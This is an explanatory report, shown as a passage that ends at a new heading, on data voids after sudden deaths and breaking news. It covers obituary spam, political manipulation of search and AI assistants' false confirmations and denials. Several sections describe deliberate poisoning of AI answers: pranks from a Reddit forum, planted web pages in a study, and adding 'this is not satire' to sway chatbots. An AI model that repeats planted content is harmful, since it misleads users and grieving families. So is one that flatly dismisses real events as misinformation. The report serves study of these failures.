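# How AI assistants should answer about breaking news and recent deaths before reliable sources exist

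## What is a data void, and why do sudden events create one?

A data void is a search query for which little or no reliable material exists, so whatever anyone has published dominates the results. Sudden events routinely create data voids. A name that almost nobody had searched for appears in a police bulletin or a neighbour's post, and hundreds or thousands of people search for it before anyone who knows the facts has put them online, which can take minutes, hours or days. Those people used to see a page of links, but some now ask an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot or AI summary that searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about one US adult in ten turned to chatbots for news at least sometimes.

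*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines data voids as search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Michael Golebiewski, a project manager on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term. In *Making Sense of Data Voids*, an essay for the research institute Data & Society, the researcher danah boyd recalls reading forums in 2016 where people discussed how to capture search terms that few others used, while Golebiewski watched conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers try to do this on Bing. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study of the notices Google has placed above weak results, widens the definition slightly to include queries whose results are unstable. This matters for news, where the results for a name can change completely within hours.

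Most voids go unnoticed and do little harm. Golebiewski and boyd's example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly pages that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Bing logged very few searches for the name in February 2018, and those were probably Golebiewski and boyd's own. Anyone who wrote a few pages containing the town's name could have taken over the first page of results, and few searchers would have looked further, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead anyone to the second page.

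In a longer report under the same title, Golebiewski and boyd (2019) name five types of data void. Breaking-news voids occur when an event causes a surge in searches for a name or place before legitimate reporting exists. Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators coin, surround with their own pages and then push into public discussion. Outdated terms are phrases that writers stop using before searchers do, so searches return pages from whoever still uses them. Fragmented concepts arise when two phrasings of one subject, such as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles", lead to separate sets of pages. Problematic queries are loaded questions, such as whether the Holocaust happened, that return bad pages until someone publishes good ones that outrank them.

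The breaking-news type develops faster than the others. Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, was as obscure as Harrold-Oklaunion until a gunman opened fire in a Baptist church there in November 2017. Searches for the town surged from almost none, then soon fell back to almost none. People who wanted to blame the left were already publishing posts on Twitter and Reddit that included the relevant names. According to extracts from the 2019 report in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), they chose those sites because search engines show posts from them when no other material is available.

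A search takes a second, but confirming a fact means calling the sheriff, the hospital or the family and waiting for someone to answer. Breaking-news reporters cited in *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) said that a first short item may appear perhaps 20 minutes after an event but will contain little. They also said that newsrooms withhold the names of victims and perpetrators until the authorities confirm them, so the name people are searching for arrives late. Craig Silverman wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that a claim can spread from a single tweet to dozens of news websites within minutes or hours, while stricter outlets stay silent and generally make no concerted effort to debunk it.

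EC and colleagues doubt that "void" is the right word, because in every case they plotted, some mainstream coverage came before the peak in searches. When results from the 2020 Iowa caucuses were late, several outlets were rebutting talk of a rigged vote during the surge in searches and even slightly before it. They saw good information mixed with garbage. That seems a fair description of a whole event, but a data void belongs to a query, and one event generates many queries. An early item reporting gunfire in a church fills the void for "Sutherland Springs shooting" but not the one for the gunman's motive. Their timeline fits this reading. The Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the false claim about the gunman's politics hours or even days after searches had died down, though the San Antonio Express and a few blogs corrected it sooner.

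### One death, from first post to settled record

The early window is the time between an event, or a rumour of one, and the first authoritative account of it. An authoritative source is one that is in a position to know the fact and is accountable for stating it, such as a family, a funeral home, an official body, or a news outlet that has confirmed it. In an invented example, Tobias Wrenfield, a small-town music teacher, dies in a car crash on a Friday afternoon.

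| When | What happens | What a search for his name returns |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5:40 pm | The crash | A school staff list and an old concert programme |
| 6:05 pm | A neighbour names him in the town's Facebook group; searches jump from two or three a month to several hundred an hour | The same two pages |
| 6:30 pm | The local paper reports a fatal crash, without a name | The same two pages |
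| 9 pm | The first opportunistic pages appear, with his name and "obituary" in the title and a text padded out from the Facebook post | Those pages, at the top |
| Saturday | Police confirm that a man of 54 has died and withhold his name while they reach relatives | More of those pages |
| Tuesday | The funeral home posts a notice | The notice, somewhere among the copies |
| The week after | The paper runs an obituary and the school a tribute | A settled record, with some early pages still in it |

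The data void for the crash closed within the hour, but the one for the man's name lasted four days. For most of that time, searches for his name returned only obituary spam, which consists of mass-produced death notices that earn advertising money.

If Wrenfield had been a film star, the window might have lasted an hour. A star has a publicist with a reason to issue a statement, and dozens of newsrooms know how to reach that publicist. A music teacher has one local paper, with few staff at the weekend, and relatives who are too busy with more urgent things to publish anything right away. If neither ever publishes anything, the window has no natural end. A star's name also already has years of reliable pages under it, which an opportunist has to outrank even though none of them mentions the death yet.

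A false rumour opens the same window and can be harder to close. Nobody posts a notice that a music teacher is still alive.

### How a page reaches the top of the results

A search engine keeps an index of pages its software has visited and ranks those that best match a query. The ranking uses statistical signals such as the page's text and title, the words other sites use when they link to it, what earlier searchers did, and where the searcher is. These signals are plentiful for "basketball" but barely exist for a name that people search for twice a month, and the engine still returns whatever ranks highest. In the Data & Society essay, boyd writes that search engines of that period never told users there was too little information, because their designers built them to return something.

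Google gives freshness a bigger role in ranking results when a query concerns current news, according to *Automatically generating and ranking results*. Its guide for web developers calls the systems that do this "query deserves freshness". They can lift pages that are only hours or minutes old, according to Search Engine Land's *Query Deserves Freshness*. Readers usually want this, but just after an event it favours whoever published fastest.

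When little else distinguishes the pages, the standing of the host site strongly affects how they rank. Nieman Lab describes a 2004 contest whose organisers announced a nonsense phrase that appeared nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and offered prizes for reaching the top of Google's results for it. Many search-optimisation experts competed, but Anil Dash, a popular blogger, won after writing one post and asking readers to link to it.

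Something similar holds for assistants. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 harmless falsehoods, published a single web page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Pages on a domain more than six years old were by far the most likely to appear in an answer. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to Google never appeared. Features of the writing, such as statistics and citations, made no detectable difference.

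### How an assistant turns pages into one answer

An assistant runs on a language model whose training data stop at some date, its knowledge cutoff. Anything later has to come from retrieval, the step in which the assistant searches for pages and selects those it will read before it answers. The whole sequence goes roughly like this:

1. It decides whether to search at all. The user seldom makes this choice. When Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, audited four chatbots, they left it to the chatbot, on the assumption, set out in their methodological appendix, that people typically leave such settings alone.
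2. It writes one or more queries. "Is it true about Mr Wrenfield from the high school?" might become "Tobias Wrenfield death".
3. It retrieves pages from a search engine or an index of its own.
4. It weighs them, discards some, and may go back and search again.
5. It writes a single answer, with or without links to the pages behind it.

A user who searched for Wrenfield on Friday night and got a list of links would see unfamiliar sites, near-identical headlines and no newspaper. Guerra and colleagues argue that an assistant's answer hides these warning signs, because it reads equally well whether it draws on three worthless pages or three good ones. In their experiment, 149 answers used or cited a planted page, and only 40 (26.8%) included any hedge or warning. Blending sources can also make a bad one look more credible. Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots about false claims from the Pravda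 network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, and got 30 answers that linked to the network without supporting its claims. About a third of these presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

How much the user loses depends on how well people read results pages, and the evidence suggests they don't read them very well. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on people who searched online to check a false story, and found that searching could make them more inclined to believe it. Unlike a bare list of links, an assistant can also tell the user that the only pages naming Wrenfield all repeat one Facebook post.

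Among the five types of void, breaking news gave Guerra and colleagues' planted pages their best chance. The odds of success were about 3.6 times the average across types, compared with 0.3 times for problematic queries. They suggest that recency and a connection to a real event may explain this, but they did not test it. The result is also not direct evidence about the first hours of a story. Their events were mostly exhibitions, conferences and funding announcements, the claims were like "small aircraft are always red" at the 2026 Singapore Airshow, and they collected the answers 25 days after the pages went up. By then the press had long since finished covering the airshow, and it had had no reason to discuss the colour of the aircraft. On the one heavily covered story they tried, the planted page got into one answer in nine. This is weak evidence, from a single case, that a lack of other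 sources on a claim matters more than how new the claim is.

### Three situations that look alike to the user

Someone who asks an assistant whether Tobias Wrenfield has died may get the same useless or mistaken answer for three quite different reasons.

On Friday night no reliable source exists. Only this situation is a data void in the strict sense, and more searching will not fix it.

By Wednesday the funeral home's notice is online, but the assistant may fail to retrieve it because the notice ranks below the copies or the user misspelled the name. Suzgun and colleagues wrote all 2,100 of their study's questions from same-day BBC articles, so a reliable source existed for every one. In 38.8% of the six assistants' 1,497 classified errors, the assistant had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it had found a related source with different details. The cases where it found nothing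 relevant were concentrated in questions about very local details, and a private person's death is usually that kind of detail. An assistant may also be blocked from reading the source. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it. Assistants can often find the BBC's reporting repeated in other outlets, but few outlets will repeat a funeral home's notice.

Third, the assistant may have answered without searching, using training data from before the crash, in which Wrenfield is alive and teaching. Such an answer can look good. Without web search, the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested still chose the right option on 51–61% of multiple-choice questions about news after their training cutoff, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. With search, they chose correctly on 89–97%.

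The assistant needs to know which of these three situations it is in, because each calls for a different response. In the first, it should stop and tell the user that nobody has confirmed anything. In the second, it should search differently, and in the third, it should run a search. The third is easy to detect because the system has a record of whether a search ran, but the first two are hard for the assistant to tell apart. Guerra and colleagues screened their invented claims by asking ChatGPT for everything it could find and treating a reply with little information as a sign of a void. This was reasonable because they had made up the claims themselves. With a real death, such a reply could mean either that there is nothing to find or that the search missed it. The assistant can check where a notice would appear first, such as the town's funeral homes and newspaper. If those have nothing,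 a void becomes the more likely explanation.

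## Who fills the gap after a death or a sudden event, and how?

Whoever published the first pages about Tobias Wrenfield had probably never heard of him an hour earlier. Most people who publish into a data void after a death want advertising money. After an attack or a disaster, people with a political story to push also publish into the void, and a few others plant false reports of deaths for fun.

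### How obituary spam works

Faisal Shah Khan, an internet marketer in New Delhi, described his routine to The New York Times for a 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. His site was the first the reporters found that had posted about Matteo Sachman, a Georgetown University student who had just died on the New York subway.

Khan uses Google Trends, a public tool, to see which searches have risen over periods as short as the past hour. He enters "obituary", "accident" and "death", and the tool lists other searches made by people who searched for those words. In the first days of January 2024, these included "Matteo Sachman obituary" and "Matteo Sachman subway accident". Khan, who was in India and didn't know Sachman, learned of his death from the searches of Sachman's friends and acquaintances before any newspaper had reported it.

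Other operators start from death announcements on Facebook. For CNET's *Digital Grave-Robbing* (2025), a reporter whose sister had died watched dozens of cases in which someone posted the news of a death and, within hours, a dozen accounts were sharing links to AI-written obituaries.

The operator then needs material for an article. Khan could guess from the searches how Sachman had died, and a LinkedIn page supplied a work history. He could then have a language model turn these details into a short article. One prompt that appeared on his site by accident specified "a conversational style, using personal pronouns, rhetorical questions and analogies". If a funeral notice already exists, an operator can pad that out instead. Chris Mohney and his siblings wrote a concise obituary of their father, and less than two days later Mohney found padded versions of it among the top search results. According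 to Fast Company Middle East's *AI-written obituaries are compounding people's grief*, these credited his father with honours from the Korean War, in which he never saw combat.

Websites were copying obituaries before generative AI. MPR News' *Obituary websites try to make a killing* (2018) describes sites that took published obituaries and surrounded them with links to flower sellers. Those sites had to wait for a real notice, but Khan only needs people to be searching.

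The titles and text follow the likely queries, which are the name plus "obituary", "cause of death" or "what happened". This leads to some of the worst errors, because searchers most want to know the cause of death, which the operator is least likely to know. Pages about Sachman reported that someone had stabbed him in a Bronx station, when he had fallen onto the tracks in Manhattan. The CNET reporter's sister died of lymphoma, but her fake obituary gave the cause as autism. Nancy Arnold told Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, that a search for her 20-year-old son's name returned "maybe 25 or 30" such sites, with false accounts of how he died and where he grew up. An operator who treats search trends as evidence can also state mourners' guesses as fact.

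These pages can appear first because families generally publish an obituary within a week of a death but rarely in the first day or two, according to CNET. Chris Silver Smith, a search consultant, lost his brother-in-law in a car crash late on a Friday in 2023, and the family learned of it the next night. Within a couple of days, he found several spam obituaries. "Families can't get official obits out that quickly", he wrote in a post quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Obituary Spam On Google Too Fast & Out Of Control* (2023).

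Most of the money comes from display adverts, which are placed through a chain of intermediaries, so a brand may not know where its adverts appear. Marketing Brew's *How spammy sites that rip off obituaries suck up ad dollars* (2021) names Nike and Nordstrom among the brands whose money reached such sites, nearly all of which had a direct advertising account with Google. Some brands may block their adverts from pages containing words like "death", but these filters can block legitimate pages. One brand-safety tool rated 77% of nearly 100 obituaries in The Economist unsafe for advertisers, while Marketing Brew's reporter saw a running-shoe advert beneath a fake obituary of a three-year-old. Joshua Braun, who studies profit-driven hoaxes, told CNET that spam sites inflate their page views with bots and need some human readers to keep advertisers' systems from detecting this.

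The pages usually drop in search results once real notices appear, which CNET found took a day or two. By the time Sachman's family published a paid obituary, four days after his death, most of the people who wanted to know about it had already looked. The false stories then moved down the results but didn't disappear.

### Three documented cases

Bill Slawski, a well-known writer on how search engines work, died in 2022. The trade site Search Engine Land reported his death, and less than 24 hours later its writer Danny Goodwin searched for "bill slawski obituary". No news site or funeral home had published one. Search Engine Land's *Google search results spam for 'Bill Slawski obituary'* describes the pages that came up instead. One attributed his death to a broken leg. Another placed his wife and children at his deathbed, then added that details of his partner were unavailable. A third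 called him a "web site positioning skilled", apparently a word-substitution program's version of "search engine optimisation expert". A reliable report of Slawski's death was already online, but mourners searching for an obituary had no reliable one to find. Goodwin points out that many of them would have been looking for funeral arrangements.

Beth Mazur, a campaigner for people with chronic fatigue syndrome, died in December 2023. After an organisation she had co-founded posted a message about her death, at least six obituaries appeared saying that she and her former partner, Brian Vastag, had both died. Vastag saw them while travelling to the city where Mazur had died. At least three or four people believed he was dead, he told CNN in *Scammers posted obituaries declaring them dead. They were very much alive* (2024), and the fake obituaries pushed the real news of Mazur's death further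 down the search results. Mia Sato, who investigated the case for The Verge, offered a likely explanation in Marketplace's *Why are fake obituaries cluttering Google — and upsetting loved ones?* (2024). One site appeared to have fed ChatGPT an opinion piece that Mazur and Vastag had written together and published the summary, which is apparently how Vastag came to be reported dead too.

Obituaries can also appear for people who are still alive. Some were published in January 2024 for Deborah Vankin, a Los Angeles Times writer, who suspects that her article about her fear of driving on freeways had increased searches for her name. Stein (2024), in *An American journalist read her own obituary online*, describes how a woman Vankin was about to interview looked her up, found an obituary and phoned the newspaper to ask whether the interview was still on.

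Secureworks' *Are Scammers Using AI to Enhance Fake Obituary Sites?* describes fake obituary sites that make money by means other than display adverts. Researchers at the security company traced one obituary from February 2024 to six sites within 48 hours of the death. The wording differed slightly, but every version took its details from the same social-media post, so a reader comparing the sites would have seen them agree even though they shared a single source.

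Some of the fake memorial sites Secureworks examined sent visitors directly to dating or pornography sites. Others displayed a CAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to prove they are human, and clicking it installed browser notifications or pop-up adverts. The notifications showed false virus warnings under the names of well-known products such as McAfee. Buttons in the warnings led to genuine antivirus subscription pages through links that paid the scammers a commission on each sale. The researchers saw no malware on the sites but warned that other criminals could use the same set-up to deliver it.

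### What the operators earn

Reported incomes vary enormously, and most of the figures are somebody's estimate.

| Operator or site | Reported income | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, across numerous sites | Thousands of dollars a month | His own claim, in the NZ Herald |
| Khan, the same sites | Probably under $100 a month | Marketing experts' estimate, in the same article |
| "Harry John", who runs obitsfarewell.com | About $100 a week | A figure CNET gives in passing |
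| SarkariExam.com | Under $100 in two years | An advertising exchange's statement to Check My Ads |

Only the last figure comes from a company that paid out the money, and it covers one of the ten exchanges that Check My Ads contacted about the site. The other figures are hard to reconcile with each other. The experts in the New York Times investigation estimated that an article like Sachman's obituary earns a penny or two a month. At that rate, making $100 a week would require more than 20,000 articles earning at once, which seems unlikely for a six-month-old site run by one man in Nigeria with one paid helper. Either the experts' estimate is too low or John earned most of his money from the accident and crime stories he also publishes.

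John told CNET that he writes up the news, has ChatGPT rework the text, posts it to his site and shares the link on Facebook. He also insisted that he double-checks every death, but that seems hard to do properly when a page earns a few cents, which won't pay for a phone call to a funeral home. Such low earnings also push operators to publish more. One site Sato looked at published hundreds of stories a day, with some bylines appearing on 20 a day. Three of its author portraits looked AI-generated, and the site deleted those authors after she contacted it.

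### Political actors after attacks and disasters

After the church shooting in Sutherland Springs, people trying to shape the search results paired the word "Antifa", a label for loosely organised anti-fascist activists, first with the town's name and then with the gunman's. Golebiewski and boyd write that within hours the group had influenced the first page of results and got "Antifa" into the suggestions that appear as people type a search. According to the extracts in Nieman Lab, the group also used fake Twitter accounts to ask journalists whether the gunman might have left-wing ties, a question that would waste a newsroom's time even if the answer was no.

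Newsweek covered the campaign under the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Google's results page cut off the last few words. Search engines give news outlets more weight than anonymous posts, so an article about the false claim made the claim more visible.

On the Sunday evening of the shooting, a Google search for the gunman's name returned posts from a conspiracy website's best-known personality and unfounded claims that the gunman belonged to antifa. They appeared in a box of popular tweets directly below the top news stories, according to Gizmodo's *Once again Google promoted disinformation*. Nextgov's *Google's Mass-Shooting Misinformation Problem* (2017) found that reputable reporting replaced the worst results as the hours passed. But by then Google was suggesting that people add "antifa" to the gunman's name, and that longer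 query led to the Russian-backed outlet RT and small conservative sites.

The same thing happens after disasters. Nieman Lab lists the search query "notre dame fire muslims", which implies that Muslims caused the 2019 cathedral fire, as a data void. Some of the material is written long before the event. Conspiracy theorists had spent years building pages around "crisis actors", the idea that the victims of mass shootings are performers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, CNN invited one of the students to deny the theory on air. Other programmes picked up the term, more people searched for it, and the old pages appeared at the top of the results.

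Established political websites seem to have gained less from data voids than these episodes suggest. *Disinformation optimised* (Bradshaw, 2019) examined how 29 "junk news" domains reached Google's results between January 2016 and March 2019. Trained coders had marked down these widely shared sites on at least three of five criteria: professionalism, style, credibility, bias and imitation of real news outlets. SpyFu, a company that tracks search rankings for marketers, supplied 88,662 keywords for which at least one of the sites had ranked in Google's top 50 results. Bradshaw then looked closely at the keywords for which a site had ranked first.

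Only two of the 29 sites had bought adverts on Google. Infowars averaged about 2,000 clicks from its adverts and 964,000 from ordinary results. Many of the keywords for which the sites ranked first were their own names, typed by people already looking for them, and the sites held first place for these consistently. Other first-place keywords were data voids, such as "gun control myths" or "Obama homosexual", and the sites lost the top spot for most of these sooner. Bradshaw concludes that data voids brought the sites only a limited number of placements and clicks. The sites appeared in results for far fewer keywords after August 2017, by which time Google had announced changes to its ranking, while mainstream outlets saw no comparable drop.

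This is good evidence about the steady traffic of well-known, mostly right-wing American sites, but much weaker evidence about the first hours after an attack. A false claim that dominated search results on one Sunday evening could easily not show up in data covering more than three years. Much of the early material about the Sutherland Springs attack was also on Twitter and Reddit, which were not in the sample.

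### How the motive shapes the falsehood

People who publish for money write about any name that is rising in searches. They publish within hours, cover as many deaths as they can, and have no stake in any particular falsehood. Their errors are mostly filler, such as a wrong age, an invented illness, or a grieving family that may not exist. In most documented cases, the death was real but the details were wrong. Some sell a product instead of advertising space. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Biography on Amazon* describes a purported biography of the writer Kaleb Horton that went on sale soon after his death.

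Unlike obituary spammers, who have no reason to care what readers believe a week later, political actors care a great deal about the falsehood. They also choose fewer events. They want people to accept their account of who did it and why before investigators can establish the facts, so the attack is usually real and the false claim is about the culprit or the motive. They repeat one claim from many accounts and may continue after it is corrected. In the Data & Society essay, boyd recalls worrying that conspiracy theorists would use data voids to recruit people as well as to spread their messages.

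The two motives can overlap. Many of the sites in Bradshaw's sample carried adverts, and their estimated value rose around major political events. The median estimate was $5,160 in the month of the 2016 presidential election.

Some people make mischief by inventing news when nothing has happened. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum, make up stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them, and a favourite is that Vice President JD Vance died of rabies, according to Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*. The story can be absurd and take weeks to work, because the joke is getting an AI system to repeat it. Mocking the dead is a cruder form of mischief. Mantzarlis (2026), in *'Digital desecrations'*, counted more than 20 synthetic videos of Renée Good after her death in January 2026, including one that showed her joking about it. The videos wouldn't make viewers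 doubt that she had died, but they attributed words to her that she never said.

### What generative AI has changed

Obituaries were already being published quickly and in bulk before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Marketing Brew found a site that had published 5,475 articles in August 2021, most if not all of them obituaries. That is more than 170 a day, which is not obviously fewer than the "hundreds" a day Sato reported in 2024. Spammers had also filled the search results for Slawski's obituary within a day in 2022. This record casts doubt on the claim in Fast Company Middle East's article that mass-produced obituaries would have been uneconomical when people had to write them. None of these investigations measures how much the volume or speed rose after ChatGPT's release, and Stein's report for Australia's ABC says AI's share in the trade is hard to know.

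Obituaries have probably become cheaper to produce. Robert Wahl, a computer scientist who follows AI obituaries, told Karimi that free tools let people produce them for "little to no cost". His judgement is informed, but nobody in these reports compares an operator's expenses before and after adopting such tools.

The clearest change is that the writing has become more fluent. In 2022, the garbled phrase "web site positioning skilled" was immediately recognizable as a sign of fake text. In the Secureworks case, someone had expanded a short social-media post into a long tribute, apparently with AI, while keeping the original details. Fluent text removes one of the easier warning signs, though the CNET reporter still found most AI obituaries obviously fake because of their vague praise and many pop-ups.

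NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had identified 49 unreliable AI-generated news sites in May 2023 and about 1,200 by 2025. That count includes sites of every kind, and it depends partly on how hard NewsGuard looked. CNET's search found just over 20 sites that published AI obituaries. *AI is fueling a surge in celebrity death hoaxes* (Smith, 2025) gives experts' opinions about the cause of the hoaxes, not a measurement.

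Buying legitimate news sites and filling them with AI-generated articles is a newer business model that may matter more for assistants than cheap text does. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which did this under the names of invented writers. The owners claimed 50 million page views a month across all subjects. The company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, by the end of September 2026, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). A buyer of an old news site also gets its old domain, the feature that most helped a planted page get into an assistant's answer in Guerra and colleagues' experiment.

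## In what ways do assistants fail in the first hours?

Assistants make two opposite errors about new events. In a false confirmation, the assistant states as fact something that did not happen or that nobody yet knows. In a false denial, it tells the user that a real event did not happen. Suppose that on Friday night one of Tobias Wrenfield's former pupils asks whether he is dead. The assistant makes a false confirmation if it reads the spam pages and answers that he died of a heart attack, and a false denial if it answers that he is alive and that she has probably seen a hoax.

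Assistants mostly make false confirmations after searching, when they find a bad page and fail to discard it. They often make false denials because they don't search at all.

### A president dead of rabies

In June 2026, while Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance were both alive, someone typed "when did trump die of rabies" into the search engine DuckDuckGo. Its Search Assist feature, which puts AI-written answers above the search results, answered that Trump had reportedly died of rabies on 7 June, shortly after Vance died of it. The answer had separate headings for the date and circumstances of death.

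The story came from r/poisonai, the prank forum on Reddit, which opened in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by the summer. Dozens of posts mourned Vance, and people replying to them played along, even complaining about AI models answering that he was alive. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) quotes a post about Trump's death that hardly anyone would mistake for news. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. tells Trump that a bite from Vance will give him superpowers, citing an article Kennedy wrote at 14 "in red crayon". The post gives Vance's age at death as 205.

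A site called WKNA49 then published the story in the style of a news report, with most signs of a joke gone. The passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* attributes the information to "sources familiar with the situation" and calls the crayon article "literature Kennedy produced during his youth". The site also looked like a local West Virginia broadcaster's, and Tom's Guide took it for an official news channel.

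Small changes in wording can matter. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a BBC journalist who put an invented article online to see which chatbots would repeat it. ChatGPT repeated it, but Claude didn't. Some chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so he added "this is not satire", and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously.

Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article alongside an ABC News report that AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) describes as unrelated. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and didn't mention Trump. DuckDuckGo has not explained why the two pages were paired, but a likely reason is that hardly any pages matched the whole query, since no reliable outlet had reason to write about Trump and rabies. The planted article did match, and the ABC report matched the part about dying of rabies. Anyone who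 read the answer without clicking the links would have thought that a local station and a national network agreed. Search Assist answers link to only one or two sources, according to DuckDuckGo's help pages, so a single irrelevant source can make up half the apparent evidence.

Search Assist would have caught the error if it had checked that each cited page mentioned Trump's death, or if it had run a second search for Trump's name alone, which would have found more than two weeks of news about a living president. The question also contained a false premise, because it asked when Trump died. Gray writes that users got the same answer when they asked whether the president was dead. That would be a worse failure, because that question assumes nothing, but the screenshot behind the original news story shows only the question about when he died.

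DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said, accurately, that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". Assistants also confirm false claims when nobody is trying to trick them.

### Other routes to a false confirmation

On 21 August 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above some search results, described the funeral of Jacklyn Bezos, the mother of Amazon's founder. It said that Elon Musk had attended and Eminem had performed. Her death was real, but there was a data void about the funeral. According to the news aggregator Particle's *Google Corrects AI Overview That Falsely Claimed Eminem Performed*, the claims came from low-quality websites, including BBCmovie.cc, and from a Facebook post with AI-generated images. Photographs published that Friday showed a small private service in West Miami, and Google fixed the summary over the weekend.

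A false report can also bypass retrieval if a user pastes it into the conversation. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed Al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. Within hours, social media posts were crediting an "Edward Crabtree" instead. In *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, Atkinson (2025) traced the name to The Daily, a site registered on the day of the attack. Its article included an "exclusive interview" from Crabtree's hospital bed and put the attack on Saturday afternoon rather than Sunday evening, when it happened.

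Grok, the chatbot that answers questions publicly on the social network X, at first correctly named the person who disarmed the gunman. After a user gave it the text of the fake article, it replied that Crabtree had done it, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Guerra and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant would probably not have found the article by searching on its own, because the site was only hours old.

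Grok went on to give Crabtree's name to other people, including someone who had asked for help with a children's book. Information Age doesn't establish how the name spread between conversations. Grok may have drawn on posts on X, which by then included its own. After users repeatedly corrected it, Grok mostly named Ahmed again and could explain where the false name had come from.

A usually reliable source can briefly be wrong. In August 2026, vandals edited the Wikipedia page of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Google's search results then reported that he had died, according to the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). An assistant that trusted Wikipedia and ignored unfamiliar sites would have made the same error.

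### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and Perplexity also denied it. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Claude and Google's assistant got it right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Wired had consulted, points out that accurate reports were already online when Wired asked, so there was no data void.

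Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. In *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, instead blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

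Searching costs money and slows the answer, so assistants don't do it for every question. An automated process, which the Tow Center calls routing, uses the question and its context to determine whether to search. The companies don't disclose how their routing works. According to the Tow Center, the model may wrongly treat its training data as sufficient.

If so, assistants are especially likely to get surprising news wrong. A model trained on data up to 2024 has thousands of pages in which Maduro is president and none in which American soldiers have captured him, so the question of whether the United States has captured him seems to have a known answer. A question about today's weather, by contrast, obviously needs a search. This would also explain how an assistant can miss one of the biggest stories of the year while answering routine news questions correctly.

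The Tow Center's retest is strong evidence against Wired's explanation, but weaker evidence that the routing was inconsistent. The retest was a single question asked two days later, and OpenAI could have changed something in between. Marcus found that ChatGPT had stopped making the error a couple of hours after Wired's test and assumed, without offering proof, that OpenAI had patched it. Asking the same question fifty times in the first hour and recording whether ChatGPT searched each time would have distinguished erratic routing from a later repair.

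Perplexity gave a different explanation. Its spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that something about the wording or context made the system use less computing power to answer it, so the answer may have relied on old data. If that is right, a filter for suspicious questions helped produce the false denial. A question that looks suspicious because its premise is startling needs more searching.

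### Why blaming misinformation makes a denial worse

Both assistants also suggested why the user might believe something untrue. ChatGPT listed sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and confusion between sanctions and military action. Perplexity wrote, "If you're seeing sensational claims, they likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". It had mentioned that its information dated from late 2025, which might have warned a careful reader that the answer was out of date, but attributing the claims to misinformation undid that warning.

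If the assistant had said "I don't know", the user would have lost only a minute checking a news site. A plain "no" is worse because it gives the user a reason to stop looking. Blaming misinformation also discredits the user's source, which in this case may have been a newspaper with the correct story. When a second newspaper reports the capture, the user already has a reason to dismiss that report as misinformation too. The Columbia Journalism Review article argues that such answers may persuade users that someone has manipulated them.

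This is an argument, and neither Wired nor the Tow Center measured how the answers affected anyone's beliefs. Some expert opinion supports it. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online. If Wrenfield's former pupil has read about the crash in a post by a neighbour she has never met, she may well believe the assistant over the post, and may then tell her old classmates that the news is a hoax.

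Warnings about misinformation are useful when the story is false, as with the one about Trump and rabies. But calling a story misinformation is a factual claim about where it came from, and an assistant needs evidence for that claim, such as a published fact check or a page it can identify as the origin of the rumour. An assistant that hasn't searched has no such evidence about a new story, so calling the Maduro story misinformation would have been a guess even if the story had been false.

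Meta's assistant had made a similar denial in July 2024, about the shooting of Donald Trump, as Futurism reported.

### Both errors after one killing

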